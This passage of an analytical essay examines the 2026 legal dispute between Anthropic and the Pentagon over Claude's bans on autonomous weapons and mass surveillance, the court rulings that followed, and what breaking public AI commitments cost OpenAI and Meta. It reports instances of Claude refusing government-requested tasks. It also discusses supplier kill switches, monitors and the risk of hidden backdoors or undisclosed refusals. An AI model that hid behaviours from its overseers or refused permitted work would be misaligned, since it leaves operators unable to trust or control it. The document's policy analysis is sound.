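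### Why the customer objects to control

To enforce its red lines, a company would want to see how a customer uses its model and be able to stop that use. Michael warned against this kind of power in the March 2026 memorandum that justified the Pentagon's action against Anthropic. He wrote that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought someone had crossed a red line.

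Anthropic turned out to have no power to shut off its model after deployment, which became important in its lawsuit. But military customers would have reason to fear a supplier that did. Soldiers could die if a model stopped working because a classifier wrongly flagged a prompt. An enemy who broke into the supplier's systems might also be able to shut the model off, and a supplier that could read military prompts would hold secrets worth stealing.

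Officials also dislike having to ask permission. Michael told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. The court described this as an offer to allow exceptions, and Anthropic may well have meant to be flexible, but an officer during an operation would probably see it as a veto.

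Officials are also dissatisfied when the supplier sets all its limits in advance. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that a government lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the D.C. Circuit that Claude might contain red lines "that the government isn't aware of". Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, answered that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission. That addresses changes after delivery, but a model can still contain a refusal that nobody found in testing. The Pentagon reduces this risk by testing a model on prompts that resemble real tasks before approving it, though it cannot test every possible prompt.

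The Pentagon worries about decisions like Microsoft's in Israel, where an intelligence unit lost services it was using because the company concluded that the unit had broken the rules. Opponents of mass surveillance can reasonably welcome that decision, but defence ministries may conclude that they should keep important data where no supplier can cut off their access.

This creates a dilemma for suppliers. Anthropic defended itself by showing how little it could do after deployment. It told the appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch", as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported. That should reassure a commander who fears sabotage, but it also means Anthropic's two bans depended heavily on the Pentagon choosing to obey them.

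If OpenAI controls its classifiers as fully as it says, it could interrupt military work much as Michael feared Anthropic would. The Pentagon signed with OpenAI anyway, perhaps because it trusts OpenAI more, as thezvi believes, or because it has the right to approve changes to the classifiers. That right would leave OpenAI with less control than its description suggests. Trump's June memorandum may also make it harder for OpenAI to keep whatever control it has.

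Some kinds of supplier control should worry a customer less than others. A supplier can disclose in advance what its model will refuse, and let the military test those refusals before anyone depends on the model. It can decline to supply the next version instead of interrupting the current one. Cleared inspectors from outside the command could also read the logs and detect a breach without giving the company access to military secrets. Claude Gov's monitor already records risk scores, so inspectors could start with those if the Pentagon let them. Anthropic would still need a lawful way to learn what they found.

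## What happened when Anthropic kept its limits

Anthropic could not monitor or interrupt the Pentagon's use of Claude, so the Pentagon could have broken the company's two remaining bans without Anthropic noticing. The Pentagon still excluded the company over them. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results on what the government could do in response to the bans.

### The talks and the ultimatum

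The dispute grew out of a plan in autumn 2025 to offer Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available to the department, its contractors and their subcontractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not list the restrictions the company had dropped.

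Between 4 December and 4 March, Amodei and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses. Amodei explained why Anthropic wanted to keep the two bans, and Michael asked the company to trust the Pentagon and its principle of "all lawful use cases". Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, called these private negotiations "staid and respectful".

The public argument was rougher. Amodei published an essay in January on the misuse of AI by democracies, then gave an interview to the New York Times on 12 February. News reports described both positions using unnamed sources, and quoted Hegseth saying the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Both negotiators wrote in their emails that they were worried about the "noise".

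The military had reportedly used Claude in the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. This was apparently the operation behind the disputed conversation between an Anthropic executive and a contractor.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If they refused, he said, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. He was therefore threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to the armed forces or as something they could not do without. By Heck's account,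 which the government did not dispute, Hegseth did not suggest at the meeting that Claude was unsafe or insecure.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

Executives spoke for the company throughout. Amodei negotiated, and the main evidence in court about how Claude works came from Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of public sector, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer. Kaplan was the closest of the three to a safety official, since he had also served as the Responsible Scaling Officer who approved model releases. Anthropic's researchers supplied evidence for Amodei's argument, but Lin's 59-page order contains nothing about whether any of them saw the drafts, helped choose which two bans to keep, or agreed to drop the others. The lawsuits concerned the government's conduct,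 so neither side had much reason to present Anthropic's internal discussions to the court.

### The orders of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time. He said Anthropic was trying to make the military obey the company's terms of service instead of the Constitution.

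A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was ordering the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this barred a company that sold boots to the army from paying for Claude to help with its accounts. Hegseth also expected Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Anthropic later pointed out that it was odd to make contractors drop it at once as a danger while the Pentagon could safely keep using it.

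Agencies began to comply the same day. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal staffing, blocked access to Claude, and State Department officials told colleagues to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The agency that runs the nuclear weapons stockpile issued stop-work orders. Many civilian bodies also complied, including the regulator of mortgage finance.

The formal paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum on 2 March, the next business day, and Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Within days, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from every departmental system within 180 days.

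### Why the Pentagon called Anthropic a risk

Michael's memorandum begins from the fair concern that nobody can fully inspect how AI models work. He warned that a supplier could hide biases or "backdoors" (secret ways into a system) in its model, or change how the model behaved. He also feared "drift", meaning that Claude might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. If the supplier was hostile, soldiers would be relying on an opaque system that an opponent controlled.

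He then had to explain why Anthropic counted as hostile. He wrote that the risk had grown in stages during the negotiations, rising when the company insisted on terms stricter than the law and again when it asked for what he called "an approval role" in operations. It rose further, he said, when Anthropic used the talks for publicity and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Finally, he cited the executive's question about a military operation, which he said the existing contract clearly permitted.

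Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operated without human involvement, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. For the Pentagon, the argument was therefore about who decides what Anthropic's bans on these uses cover.

The government gave up part of this case once Anthropic presented its evidence. In a 17 March declaration, Michael still called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, he discussed only the danger of new versions. Government lawyers eventually told Lin that real-time access was not the Pentagon's true concern. They said it feared that Anthropic might build its "moral and policy judgments" into a future model without telling the customer. Roger Parloff, who covered the July hearing for the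 legal site Lawfare, reported the same worry about undisclosed guardrails.

This later version is more reasonable, but it applies to every AI supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case against Anthropic in particular depended on trust. The Pentagon had cleared the company for Top Secret work while the same two bans were in force, and it had no record of any supply chain concern before 2 March. A contractor's background report on Anthropic, dated two days after Hegseth's ultimatum, contained no such concern either.

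Government lawyers also cited Amodei's leaked memo to his staff as another reason for distrust. In it he accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of telling "straight up lies" about their deal, and said he thought the administration disliked Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump. The memo cannot have been one of Hegseth's reasons for signing the determination, because it appeared in the press on 4 March, a day after he signed. Still, an official who read it might well doubt that the two sides could work together.

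### Two laws and two lawsuits

Hegseth used two similar statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010 and protects the Pentagon's national security systems. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition covers "any person" rather than an adversary, and includes the risk that they may "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or manipulate how it works. Under either law, the official must first determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

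Only the D.C. Circuit may review an exclusion under the 2018 act, but a supplier can challenge the use of the 2010 law in an ordinary trial court, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. In California it also challenged Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which the D.C. Circuit did not have to judge.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin temporarily blocked all three measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech.

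Under the test she applied, Anthropic had to show that its public criticism was a substantial motive for the government's actions, and the government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without the criticism. Much of her evidence came from the officials' own statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had cited its conduct in the press as a reason the risk had grown.

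The government replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that officials had kept negotiating after the company's public statements, when they would presumably have walked away if they had wanted to punish speech. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the same emails. Michael was still trying to sign a contract two days after calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", and she found that hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. She thought the government might have been willing to make a quiet deal once it had punished the company in public.

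She also ruled that Anthropic did not fit the 2010 law's definition of a risk. In her reading, Congress was worried about covert acts such as planting malicious code, and the Pentagon's own 2012 instructions referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Anthropic had stated its terms openly and offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. She wrote that an IT vendor "does not become a potential adversary of the United States" by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on its terms.

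The Pentagon had also skipped several safeguards. It never explained, internally or to Congress, which milder measures it had considered. Its regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic on the Pentagon's behalf. Michael said his office had taken over such work for AI after a reorganisation, though the Pentagon had not changed the regulation.

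The government also gave Anthropic no chance to respond before acting. Lin thought this mattered a great deal because the company could easily have corrected Michael's belief that it could shut Claude off. Nine days earlier, the D.C. Circuit had decided that the government should have heard from Hesai, a Chinese technology firm, before listing it as a Chinese military company. Lin saw no reason to give an American company less opportunity to respond.

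Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic was the easiest part of the case. The government admitted that no statute allowed the ban and did not try to defend it, although in March it had refused to accept a court order against the ban. But Lin rejected some of Anthropic's claims, including its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which had backed the government, accepted one of Lin's main points, that invoking "national security" should not end judicial review. But Thayer thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier keeps some control over lawful uses of its product.

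### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order, in which the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges, Trump appointees Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all, Bloomberg Government reported.

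On 25 September Katsas and Rao upheld the exclusion. Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk of the kind the 2018 act covers. He explained that Anthropic admitted building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped tasks government users requested. There had also been a dispute over whether the contractual bans applied to an ongoing operation overseas. These facts left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended".

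Katsas described Claude's training at some length, including Amodei's statement that it gives the model an "identity, character, values, and personality". Anthropic presents this as a way of making Claude behave well, but a general may take it to mean that part of a weapons system has its own opinions.

On free speech, Katsas agreed with Lin that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion seriously harmed the company. But he required Anthropic to prove that the speech had caused the exclusion, and thought it had failed to do so. His reasoning, quoted at length in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), relies on the order of events. The Pentagon gave Anthropic its $200 million agreement in 2025 despite years of advocacy, kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay, and acted only when he refused the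 "all lawful uses" term. Katsas dismissed the insults in Hegseth's post as rhetoric and noted that Hegseth also complained at length in the post about the refusal.

Katsas also rejected the due process claim. The 2018 act lets an official delay notice when an urgent national security interest requires it, and he found that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given it a fair chance to object. Anthropic asked the Pentagon to reconsider, but by early June the Pentagon had decided to keep the exclusion in place.

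Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that the 2018 act did not authorise the action against Anthropic, so she did not need to decide whether the action also violated the First Amendment. Kevin Frazier criticised the majority on similar grounds in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026). He argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

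### Why the courts disagreed

The statutes explain some of the difference. Lin could ask whether Anthropic was an adversary, and it plainly was not. Katsas only had to ask whether "any person" might manipulate the product, a much easier test to meet. But the 2018 act also uses the words "sabotage" and "maliciously", so it is unclear whether Congress meant it to cover a company that announces its restrictions in advance. Henderson's vote shows that a judge could reject the exclusion without finding any bad motive by the government.

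The two courts also gave different accounts of the same events. Lin discussed only the blocked prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found no sign that the agency was unhappy with Anthropic's fix. Katsas counted more than one such episode and treated them as evidence of what Claude might do in a war. He also saw a dispute over an ongoing operation, while Lin saw an unexplained question from one executive and no attempt to stop anything. Neither court suggested that Claude had failed the military during the raid.

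The motive can't be inferred from the timing, because Amodei made the final refusal and the public criticism in the same statement, on 26 February. Michael's memorandum is better evidence. He listed the contract terms first, but he also wrote that Anthropic's behaviour in the press had made the risk worse, and it is hard to see how giving a newspaper interview could make software more dangerous. Lin is therefore more convincing on motive. Katsas is more convincing on the narrower point that the Pentagon would probably have stopped buying Claude even if Amodei had refused without commenting publicly, because it had told every supplier to accept the same clause.

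The government could end a contract without finding that Anthropic endangered national security. It justified the finding by saying that Claude would still reach the Pentagon inside other companies' products. That is a sensible reason to want something broader than cancellation, but Lin noted that Michael did not mention it in his memorandum and that ordinary purchasing rules already have ways to deal with risky subcontractors.

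### What the dispute cost

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers asked the company what the measures meant for them. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year replaced Claude with a rival's model for its civilian work with the Food and Drug Administration.

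These figures were Anthropic's own forecasts, and the company had an interest in making the damage look large. The government offered no competing figures and pointed instead to Anthropic's growing revenue and rising valuation in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her own order had suspended the measures after less than a month. The billions are therefore what Anthropic expected to lose if Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings lasted. Nobody has published a figure for what it has lost under the narrower exclusion that survived.

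The Pentagon work went to OpenAI and other competitors, but the industry's trade groups sided with Anthropic. TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and two other associations told the court that their members faced "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". Some members were already selling the government products that included work done with Claude, and did not know whether they had to remove it. The Industry Trade Associations' *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) also argued that the Pentagon had in effect barred Anthropic from government contracting without the usual process, and that its dispute with the company did not justify the harm to the rest of the industry. The associations' members feared that the Pentagon could treat them the same way.

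CCIA warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The exclusion does not require that, but a contractor that earns far more from the Pentagon than it saves by using Claude may decide that checking every project is not worth the trouble. Anthropic can therefore lose customers whom the exclusion does not legally cover.

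It is harder to show that the case has changed how other AI companies negotiate. Google accepted weak terms two months after the designation, which fits the trade groups' fears, but it had been moving towards military work for years. Separately, 38 people working in AI warned the California court that the measures would "chill open deliberation" among the experts who best understand how the technology could go wrong. If they are right, safety staff will be among those who become more careful about what they say.

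### Where the cases stand

Both rulings are in force. Lin set aside the designation under the 2010 law and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, and stopped most of the agencies in the case from carrying out Trump's order. The exclusion under the 2018 act remains, so the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts and stop its contractors from using Claude for Pentagon work, though they may still use Claude for their own business.

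On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also said Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's. The petition was still pending in late November. At that time, Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive.

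Appeals in the California case, including any appeal of Lin's final judgment, go to a different appeals court, the Ninth Circuit. The government appealed Lin's temporary order there in April, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin about free speech and the full D.C. Circuit agreed with Katsas, the Supreme Court would have a good reason to hear the dispute.

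The government has not stopped using Claude. The Pentagon planned to finish moving its classified work to other models by October, but the government also took an interest in Anthropic's newer Mythos model, which is especially good at finding security flaws. Amodei discussed Mythos with senior White House officials on 17 April. News reports from around that time, which Anthropic submitted to Lin, described NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, as starting to use it. In late August Lin found that the government was still discussing work on Mythos with Anthropic "in an array of sensitive contexts", and that it had offered no evidence to explain why it would do so with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

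### What a supplier can insist on now

Neither court thought the Pentagon had to buy Claude or accept Anthropic's terms. Lin wrote that it was "undisputedly free" to choose its supplier, and her orders did not stop it from lawfully ending its contracts. A company with red lines could therefore lose its military business under either ruling, but the courts differ on what else the government may do to it.

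If Lin's approach prevails, a company that states its limits openly and lets the customer leave should risk little more than losing the sale. The government would need a concrete reason to expect sabotage, not just a sense that the company had become hard to trust.

Under Katsas's approach, a company's limits on its model can themselves be a reason to exclude it. If the model has refused some government requests and there is a dispute over what the contract allows, that may be enough for a department to exclude the company from its contracts and from the work its contractors do for it. Every major supplier trains its models to refuse some things. OpenAI also claims full discretion over its safeguards and says it can update them during use, which is more control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. The Pentagon has shown no sign of wanting to exclude OpenAI, but on this reasoning the company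 is protected by officials' current trust in it.

Trained refusals were the one safeguard that still worked after Anthropic delivered Claude, but they were also the first thing Katsas cited in support of the exclusion, which puts safety researchers in an awkward position. Disclosing the refusals in advance would reduce the Pentagon's uncertainty, but it would not satisfy an official who objects to the refusals themselves.

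Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not restore its two bans to a Pentagon contract. The Pentagon could still insist on its "any lawful use" clause and turn away any company that refuses to sign it, and it would not have to call that company a risk to do so.

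## Whether breaking a public commitment costs anything

Anthropic expected to lose billions of dollars for keeping two limits. A company deciding whether to follow its example would also want to know what it would lose by dropping a limit, as OpenAI and Meta both did in 2024.

### Two bans dropped in 2024

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned weapons development and "military and warfare" use. The company then removed "military and warfare" without announcing the change, in a rewrite meant to make the page "clearer", according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). Under the new text, users still could not harm others or "develop or use weapons". A spokesperson said OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools for the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. The spokesperson would not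 say whether the remaining rule covered all military use.

OpenAI's old ban on military use was weaker than it looked. In 2023 the company would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban. The Pentagon was already experimenting with OpenAI's models through Microsoft that year, according to a Wired report summarised in Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*.

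OpenAI grew quickly after deleting the ban. Engadget's *ChatGPT has doubled its weekly active users to 200 million* reports that ChatGPT reached that number less than a year after OpenAI announced 100 million. Annualised revenue rose from $1.6 billion at the end of 2023 to $3.4 billion in summer 2024. A small boycott could go unnoticed during such fast growth, but there is no public sign of one.

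Many senior staff left OpenAI in 2024. Some mentioned safety, but most gave routine reasons, and Lazzaro (2024), in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military*, thought it impossible to tell whether the company's military ambitions played a part. In December, employees questioned a partnership with the military contractor Anduril on internal forums and doubted that OpenAI could confine its technology to defending against drones (The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*). OpenAI's leaders defended the deal.

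In November 2024, Meta made an exception for the US government to the acceptable use policy for its Llama models. The policy had forbidden "military, warfare, nuclear industries" and other uses, Deccan Herald reported. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, named 14 companies that would help bring Llama to government agencies, including Anduril, Palantir and Lockheed Martin. Scale AI was already adapting Llama to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Clegg did not mention the ban, and wrote that countries using AI for national security were responsible for deploying it ethically.

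No public evidence shows that Meta lost staff, customers or contracts over the change. Its customers also had little money to withhold, because Llama is free to download and Meta earns its money from advertising.

Neither company had an obvious competitor that still refused all military work, so customers who disliked the change could complain but could not easily switch to a comparable model. Hays found that by late 2024 OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all decided that such work was acceptable. Google withdrew its own pledges a few months later. An investor told Hays that executives had come to believe that "working with the military, is good actually".

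### Marks for promises to the White House

In July 2023 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and three other companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on the safety and security of their models. Nine more companies signed later, including Palantir and Nvidia. The commitments came with no penalties, and the White House set up no way to monitor them.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments' own wording, based on documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

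The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple scored lowest with 13%. Small differences deserve little weight, because the paper is not always consistent. For example, Palantir's score is 37% in the text but 47% in the table.

One indicator tested whether companies had kept a promise to empower trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with misuse and harmful content. To pass, a company had to identify its team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and the start-up Inflection passed. Both had made trust and safety assessments part of their pre-launch process for models and had authorised their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. OpenAI failed this indicator despite its high overall score. Anthropic also failed, because it had described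 faster safety work as a company goal without showing what power its team had.

These marks measure disclosure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company could keep a commitment without publishing proof, and they ignored leaks and press reports that might have shown a company breaking one. They also gave credit for good steps even when a company's other conduct undermined them. Meta, for instance, got credit for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Anthropic got full marks for watermarking audio and images because it made no models that produced them.

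In two cases in 2026, the marks did not match the influence staff had. Google, which had passed, signed its classified agreement with the Pentagon despite a letter from hundreds of employees, while OpenAI, which had failed, cancelled a model's release after its researchers raised concerns. The marks may still have been right for 2024. None of the eight commitments concerned who could buy a model, so a company could meet them all and still sell to any army.

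The study is more useful as a guide to writing commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend making them precise, suited to each company's business and publicly verifiable. A company's red lines for military work can be precise and suited to its business, but public verification is very hard on a classified network.

### After one company signed and the other refused

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February 2026, and OpenAI reached its deal the next day. This gave customers the choice they had lacked in 2024. Many people can use Claude and ChatGPT interchangeably, so customers' reaction is a natural experiment, though a rough one because the government was punishing Anthropic at the same time.

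Users reacted immediately, according to estimates from the app-data firm Sensor Tower reported in Lee (2026), *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. On Saturday 28 February, US uninstalls of ChatGPT were almost four times the previous day's number, and one-star reviews rose by 775%. US downloads of Claude rose 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, and on 2 March they overtook ChatGPT's for the first time. Downloads of Google's Gemini, which had no part in the talks, rose by 9% over the same period, so a general rise in interest in AI explains only a little of Claude's gain.

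The effect on ChatGPT's user numbers was much smaller. Daily US users fell 13% on the Saturday, but Lee put them only 2% below the previous week. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. If one in 100 of ChatGPT's mobile users had switched to Claude, Claude's mobile audience would have grown by 60% and ChatGPT's would have shrunk by only 1%.

Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that Claude rose to first place in Apple's US App Store. Claude had already been climbing before the refusal, from 124th in late January to somewhere in the twenties by 22 February. The boycott campaign QuitGPT said around 2.5 million people had pledged to cancel their subscriptions, according to Outlook Business' *‘Cancel ChatGPT' Movement*. Making a pledge or uninstalling the app does not cancel a subscription, and OpenAI has not published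 how many people cancelled over the deal.

Polls showed broad sympathy for Anthropic's position, but far more people agreed with Anthropic than stopped using ChatGPT. In a Morning Consult survey of 1,976 US adults on 25 February, before the refusal, 53% said AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, while 29% said they must give the military full access (ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026)). In March, nearly half of the 1,541 registered voters in Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) sided with Anthropic over Hegseth. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that has criticised the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, commissioned another March poll and reported that three-quarters of Americans supported limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons.

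Business customers were moving towards Anthropic too. In April, 34.4% of the businesses in an index kept by Ramp, a corporate card company, were paying for Anthropic's products and 32.3% for OpenAI's, the first time Anthropic had led. But Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* shows that Anthropic's share had quadrupled over the previous year, while OpenAI's had barely grown. Most of that growth came before the dispute, so the refusal can't explain it.

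Anthropic's revenue raises the same difficulty. Anthropic (2026) put its "run rate" above $30 billion in early April, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Willison (2026) reports that it had passed $47 billion by May, and explains that companies typically calculate a run rate by multiplying the latest month's revenue by 12. The number of customers spending at least $1 million a year rose from 500 to more than 1,000 between the end of February and early April. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic taps Google and Broadcom for yet more AI chips* (2026) took this as a sign that the dispute had not held the company back as much as feared. That is a fair reading, but large companies choose models mainly for the work they can do, and Anthropic has not said how many customers came because of its stand.

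There is even less evidence about hiring. Gizmodo reported that before OpenAI's deal, 96 of the company's employees signed a letter asking their leaders to keep refusing the Pentagon's demands. After the deal, research scientist Aidan McLaughlin wrote publicly that it was not "worth it". Caitlin Kalinowski resigned a week later. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published figures on job applications, rejected offers or departures that would show whether researchers changed employers over the deal.

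### Why OpenAI changed its terms

OpenAI's amendment of 2 March is the best evidence that public pressure can change a contract. Altman asked for the amendment within three days of the deal, and told employees that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", Axios reported. The new wording addressed the critics' main complaint, which was about purchased data.

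It is harder to say whose pressure mattered. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) describes objections from users, lawyers and OpenAI's own staff within the same few days. Some employees wanted independent lawyers to read the whole contract and explain it to them. OpenAI might have feared losing researchers more than subscribers, or it might have accepted that its lawyers had left a gap. OpenAI says the Pentagon had always agreed with it on domestic surveillance and that the new language only made this explicit.

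The Pentagon also had reasons to agree. It had just ordered its staff and contractors to stop using Claude, and would have struggled if it lost a second supplier. An official also told Axios that the added language proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the surveillance wording "a significant improvement", but pointed out that the amendment did not address autonomous weapons, the critics' other concern. Public pressure seems to have led to the change that the Pentagon found easiest to accept.

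### When a reputation is worth more than a contract

Anthropic could afford to lose its Pentagon contract, which had a ceiling of $200 million. Over two years that is at most $100 million a year, or about 0.3% of a $30 billion revenue run rate. The true figure was probably lower, because the Pentagon had committed only about $2 million at signing.

Keeping the limits paid for itself if one dollar in every 300 of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who would have left had it given in. The refusal could also have paid for itself by attracting new customers. Anthropic's run rate grew by about $21 billion between the end of 2025 and early April, and the refusal needed to cause only one dollar in 210 of that growth. Profit would be a better measure than the revenue used here, but nobody outside the company knows how profitable the Pentagon work was.

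A government ban that also affects sales to other customers changes the result. Suppose a ban would cost the company $3 billion a year, a tenth of its revenue, and the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the courts will let it stand. The expected loss is $1.6 billion a year, $100 million from the contract plus $1.5 billion from the ban. To offset that loss, the company's reputation would have to protect or bring in more than 5% of its revenue, 16 times as much as without the ban. The $3 billion figure is not high compared with the losses Anthropic forecast in court.

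In May 2026, The Next Web's *Seven AI companies signed the Pentagon's terms* called the commercial consequences for Anthropic "negligible" so far, citing the rise in the company's valuation from $380 billion in February to about $900 billion. But Judge Lin had suspended the government's broadest measures by then, so other companies can infer little from the valuation about what would happen to them without a court's protection.

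OpenAI had to weigh the same $100 million against the customers it might lose by signing. If each subscriber pays $20 a month, OpenAI would lose that much if about 417,000 of them left for a year. That is one in six of the people QuitGPT says pledged to cancel. If they all cancelled and stayed away, OpenAI would lose $600 million a year. If one in 20 did, it would lose $30 million a year, and the contract could easily be worth more than the boycott cost.

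The size of the company matters a great deal. A contract worth $100 million a year would increase the revenue of a start-up earning $200 million by half. Customers and staff would have to value the start-up's principles very highly to make up for losing that contract. A contractor that already earns most of its revenue from the Pentagon may have few other customers to impress.

Executives also look beyond the first contract. If Google expected military AI to eventually bring in $3 billion a year, refusing "any lawful use" would cost it that much even if the government never punished it. Safety staff who argue that a red line is good for business have a strong case when the contract is small, the company has many other customers and the government's only response is to buy elsewhere, but a much weaker one when the government can threaten the rest of the business.

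### Suing over a safety claim

Breaking a public commitment could bring legal costs even if customers ignored it. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that mislead reasonable consumers about something important to their choices. In 2020 it accused Zoom of promising end-to-end encryption for video calls while providing weaker security. Zoom's customers could not have checked that claim themselves, just as most users of an AI model cannot check its military safeguards. Zoom settled without paying a fine and agreed to improve its security.

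California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, also has broad laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the state's highest court let an activist sue Nike over its public statements about conditions in the factories that made its shoes. Statements about a company's ethics could therefore count as advertising. Two years later, California's voters limited such private suits to people who had lost money or property. Someone who paid for ChatGPT because of OpenAI's red lines might qualify if OpenAI's statements about them turned out to be false.

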